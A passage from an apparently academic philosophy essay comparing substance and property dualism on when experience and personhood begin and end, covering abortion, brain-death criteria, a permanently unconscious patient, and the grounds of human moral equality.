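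Swinburne gives the latest date. Asked about unborn children after a lecture at the University of Notre Dame, he said that we are not entitled to believe that a foetus has a soul until there is reason to think it is conscious, at about six months (*Swinburne Speaks on the Soul and Personal Identity*, The Irish Rover, 2025). He added that an earlier abortion might be wrong for some other reason, but he saw no good reason to call it murder.

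Frederico Bonaldo, an ethicist who was there, asked why something immaterial should begin to exist only when it starts to move a portion of matter. This slightly misses Swinburne's position, because his claim was about evidence, and he allowed that a soul might be present from conception without showing itself. That leaves the moral question of how much risk of killing a person is acceptable. Swinburne's theory of the soul cannot answer it, so two people who fully accept the theory could still disagree. A hunter who isn't sure whether a deer or a man is moving behind a bush should not shoot. If there is only a remote possibility that it is a man, and a serious reason to shoot, the answer is less clear.

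### Which physical systems have experiences

Property dualists have to say when experience begins, but they don't have to say when a soul arrives. They believe that psychophysical laws determine when experience begins, but property dualism doesn't specify what those laws are.

Chalmers has proposed one, the principle of *organisational invariance*, which says that any system with the same detailed functional organisation as a conscious being has the same kind of experiences, whatever it is made of. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's nerve cells one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same work. If her experiences faded along the way, at some stage she would insist that a tomato looked bright red when it looked dull pink to her. She would be badly wrong about her own experience though she was thinking normally. Chalmers finds this very implausible, and concludes that her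 experiences would stay the same. The principle is a claim about the laws of nature, so it is compatible with his view that zombies are conceivable.

The principle implies that a duplicate of a conscious being is conscious, but it doesn't specify which kinds of organisation produce experience. A foetal brain is not organised like an adult's, so the principle doesn't settle whether a foetus feels anything at 12 weeks or at 24. To answer that, a property dualist would need a further law, and the evidence for it would have to come mainly from creatures that can report what they feel. Physicalists have the same problem, since they also need to know which brain activity goes with experience.

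*The Conscious Mind* takes seriously the idea that a thermostat might have very simple experiences. If it did, an early embryo might have some too. Few people would conclude that it is wrong to destroy a thermostat, so a property dualist who accepted this idea would need to base moral status on something other than having experiences, such as the capacity to suffer.

Knowing when we begin to exist would not settle whether abortion is wrong either. An article from the Prindle Institute points out that even if each of us was once an early foetus, we might not have had full moral status then, and that if we did, a woman's right to control her own body might still justify abortion.

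### Whole-brain and higher-brain death

In most countries, doctors can declare a patient dead either because the circulation has stopped permanently or because the whole brain has. A US presidential commission defended the second criterion in 1981 by arguing that the brain coordinates the rest of the body. The commission thought that without a working brain, the body is no longer an organism but a set of organs that machines can keep going for a few days.

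Some of these bodies have lasted much longer than that. Joffe, Khaira and de Caen (2021), in *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions*, describe cases that the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected in 1998, including seven in which the body kept functioning for more than six months. Several brain-dead women have carried a pregnancy until the foetus could survive outside the womb. One boy lost all brain function at the age of four, and his body kept functioning for twenty years, mostly at home, on a ventilator and a feeding tube. When his heart finally stopped, an autopsy found no recognisable nerve tissue in his skull. Brain-dead bodies can also heal wounds, fight infections and go through puberty. Joffe and colleagues conclude that brain death is not the death of the organism. This is hard to deny if an organism is alive as long as its parts work together to maintain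 it.

In 2008 another presidential body, the President's Council on Bioethics, suggested that an organism is alive while it does its "fundamental vital work", which involves being open to the world, acting on it, and having a non-conscious "felt need" to do so. Joffe and colleagues object that such a need would have to be a vital principle or soul. This looks like another case of reading a soul into the wording, since a plant that grows towards the light also acts on a need of some kind. Their better objection is that a brain-dead body on a ventilator also takes in the oxygen and nutrients it needs, so the Council's definition seems to count it as alive.

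On the higher-brain definition, a person dies when she permanently loses the capacity for consciousness, even if her brainstem keeps her breathing. According to Joffe and colleagues, this implies that a patient in a permanent vegetative state is already dead and that none of us was ever a foetus. It also implies that the patient's organism has yet to die. McMahan can accept these consequences because he thinks a person and her organism can die at different times. An animalist cannot, because animalism holds that the person and the organism are the same thing. The higher-brain and organism-based definitions of death therefore reflect different views of what we are, and both views are compatible with experience being physical or non-physical.

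### Death as the loss of moral status

In *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative*, Nowak (2023) doubts that we can tell from biology when a patient has died. On one definition he considers, an organism is dead once it can no longer restore its internal balance. A haemophiliac who cut an artery with nobody nearby to help would then be dead while still awake. His broader worry is that biologists use several concepts of an organism. In *Death as the extinction of the source of value*, Nowak (2024) says that removing a brain-dead patient's heart kills an organism in a sense used by immunologists, but not in a sense from developmental biology.

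Nowak prefers an idea from the ethicist Robert Veatch. When we call people dead, certain behaviour becomes appropriate, such as mourning them, reading their wills and removing their organs. Nowak therefore defines death as the irreversible loss of a being's own moral status. He specifies "own" because a corpse may have a different kind of status, for example if a family embalms it and goes on caring for it. To decide whose status is in question, he relies on McMahan's view that we are embodied minds. He concludes that if the tests really show that the parts of the brain needed for consciousness cannot recover, brain-dead patients have died, although their remains may still be alive.

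The results of this definition depend on one premise about what we are and another about what gives us moral status. For example, an animalist who believed that every living human organism has full moral status could accept the definition and conclude that a brain-dead patient is alive as long as the body maintains itself.

Michael Nair-Collins objects to such definitions with an example that Nowak discusses. Daniel has advanced dementia but can still enjoy simple pleasures. When he was well, he asked doctors not to treat him with antibiotics once he could no longer recognise his family. If doctors owe it to him to respect that wish, their duty does not depend on anything he can now feel or want. But then they should have the same duty to Veronica, who is permanently unconscious, and to Christine, who is brain-dead. Both would then have moral status, and by Nowak's definition both would be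 alive.

Nowak replies that doctors who ignored the wishes of Veronica or Christine would not violate a duty to *them*. In his view, we owe a duty to a being for its own sake only if it can still care about something. Other duties are like the duty not to damage somebody's stove, which we owe to its owner. He may be right, but many people think that breaking a promise to a woman after her death wrongs her. If it does, the dead keep some moral status, so death cannot consist in losing it.

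### A patient who will never wake

Veronica's case shows how much each kind of dualism leaves for other premises to settle. Her diagnosis is certain, and she will never be aware of anything again. Suppose she also breathes without a machine, as patients in a vegetative state usually do. She is then alive on the whole-brain definition of death, because her brainstem is working, but dead on the higher-brain definition.

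A substance dualist has to decide whether Veronica's soul is still with her body. Moreland and Rae hold that the soul directs the body's biological processes as well as its mental life, so a living human body must have one. Reichenbach reports that they consider such a patient "fully a human person". If the brain generates the soul, as Hasker believes, damage that ends consciousness for good presumably ends the soul too, unless God preserves it.

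A substance dualist might even doubt that she is unconscious. If souls can think without brains, hers might be thinking now but unable to show it, and no brain scan could rule this out. But the same would then be true of patients under a general anaesthetic, who do not usually remember having any thoughts when they wake up.

A property dualist will say that Veronica's brain no longer has the kind of activity that the psychophysical laws link to experience, so she feels nothing. If she is an animal, she still exists, alive but permanently unconscious, whereas if she is an embodied mind, she has ceased to exist and a living organism remains.

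| View | Does Veronica still exist? | The extra premise |
|---|---|---|
| Substance dualism (Moreland and Rae) | Yes, and she is still a person | The soul keeps the body alive, so a living body has its soul |
| Substance dualism (Hasker) | Probably not, unless God preserves her | The brain generates the soul and has permanently stopped doing so |
| Property dualism with animalism | Yes | She is an animal, and the animal is alive |
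| Property dualism with the embodied-mind view | No | She is a mind, which ends when her brain can no longer support consciousness |

Physicalists who are animalists or who accept the embodied-mind view would give the same answers as the property dualists in the last two rows.

None of these answers settles what doctors may do, and their defenders' views on that question are not what one would expect from their beliefs about souls. Moreland and Rae think that Veronica is still there, but according to Reichenbach they allow doctors to withdraw food and water, because treatment is futile and patients may refuse it. Corcoran thinks that some patients in her condition are no longer persons, but he holds to a presumption against killing the organism, because God intends every human organism to constitute a person. Moreland and Rae distinguish withdrawing food from killing, so the two positions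 don't strictly conflict.

Reichenbach asks why Moreland and Rae permit this but condemn assisted suicide. Feeding can keep a patient alive for years, as it did the American patients Karen Ann Quinlan and Nancy Cruzan, so it is not futile in that sense. If it is futile because it cannot restore health, so is much treatment for people who are terminally ill. There may be a good answer, perhaps about the difference between killing and letting die, but he cannot see how the soul would help to provide it.

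### Whether equality needs a shared nature

Part of the appeal of Moreland and Rae's position is that Veronica counts for as much as anyone else. Mental abilities come in degrees, as Beckwith objected, and the philosopher Richard Arneson builds a wider dilemma on this fact. *On The Problem of Defending Basic Equality* (Friberg-Fernros, 2023) begins with that dilemma. If the basis we choose for human equality comes in degrees, it supports unequal status, and if it is all-or-nothing, it seems too flimsy to matter so much.

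Some philosophers look for an all-or-nothing basis for moral equality in the mind. George Sher suggests having a point of view on the world, with aims and reasons of one's own, which a dull or sleepy person has as completely as a genius does. Stan Husi objects that points of view can also be richer or poorer, since one creature might see courses of action open to it without being able to weigh reasons for them. Thomas Christiano accepts that rationality comes in degrees but denies that the resulting duty does. He argues that any being that can run its own life by reason is not there merely for others to use, and that this status has no degrees. Friberg-Fernros finds this promising but points out that it leaves out infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities.

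Friberg-Fernros imagines newborn twins, one of whom will acquire the relevant ability ten minutes before the other. If there is only enough medicine for one of them during those ten minutes, it seems absurd to give it to the first twin because only he has full moral status, especially if the second has a much better chance of survival. Friberg-Fernros concludes that moral status must depend on having a rational *nature*, which both twins have had from the beginning. Christiano could reply that moral status might grow gradually up to the threshold, so that ten minutes would make almost no difference. That would avoid the absurd result, but it would mean that infants have less than equal status.

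Friberg-Fernros also imagines a single dose of a serum that would make either an animal or a severely disabled human being rational. He thinks most of us would give it to the human being, because it would restore something missing in her but add something foreign to the animal. The intuition is plausible, but it may show only that she has suffered a misfortune and the animal has not. People can agree that blindness is a misfortune for a human being but not for an earthworm without basing anyone's moral status on sight.

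A shared nature is all-or-nothing, so it avoids the first half of Arneson's dilemma. The second half is harder to answer, because if reasoning makes a rational nature valuable, it is not obvious why a being that will never reason should have the full value of one that does. Defenders answer that a being's value depends on the kind of being it is and not on whether it reasons, but that is the claim in dispute.

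Appealing to a soul does not make the claim easier to defend. Having a soul is also all-or-nothing, but Moreland and Rae believe that animals have souls, so they have to base human equality on having a *human* soul, which brings back the idea of a shared nature. For property dualists who think it has no borderline cases, consciousness is all-or-nothing too. It matters morally because any creature that has it may be able to suffer, but a mouse has it as fully as a conscious human does, and Veronica does not have it.
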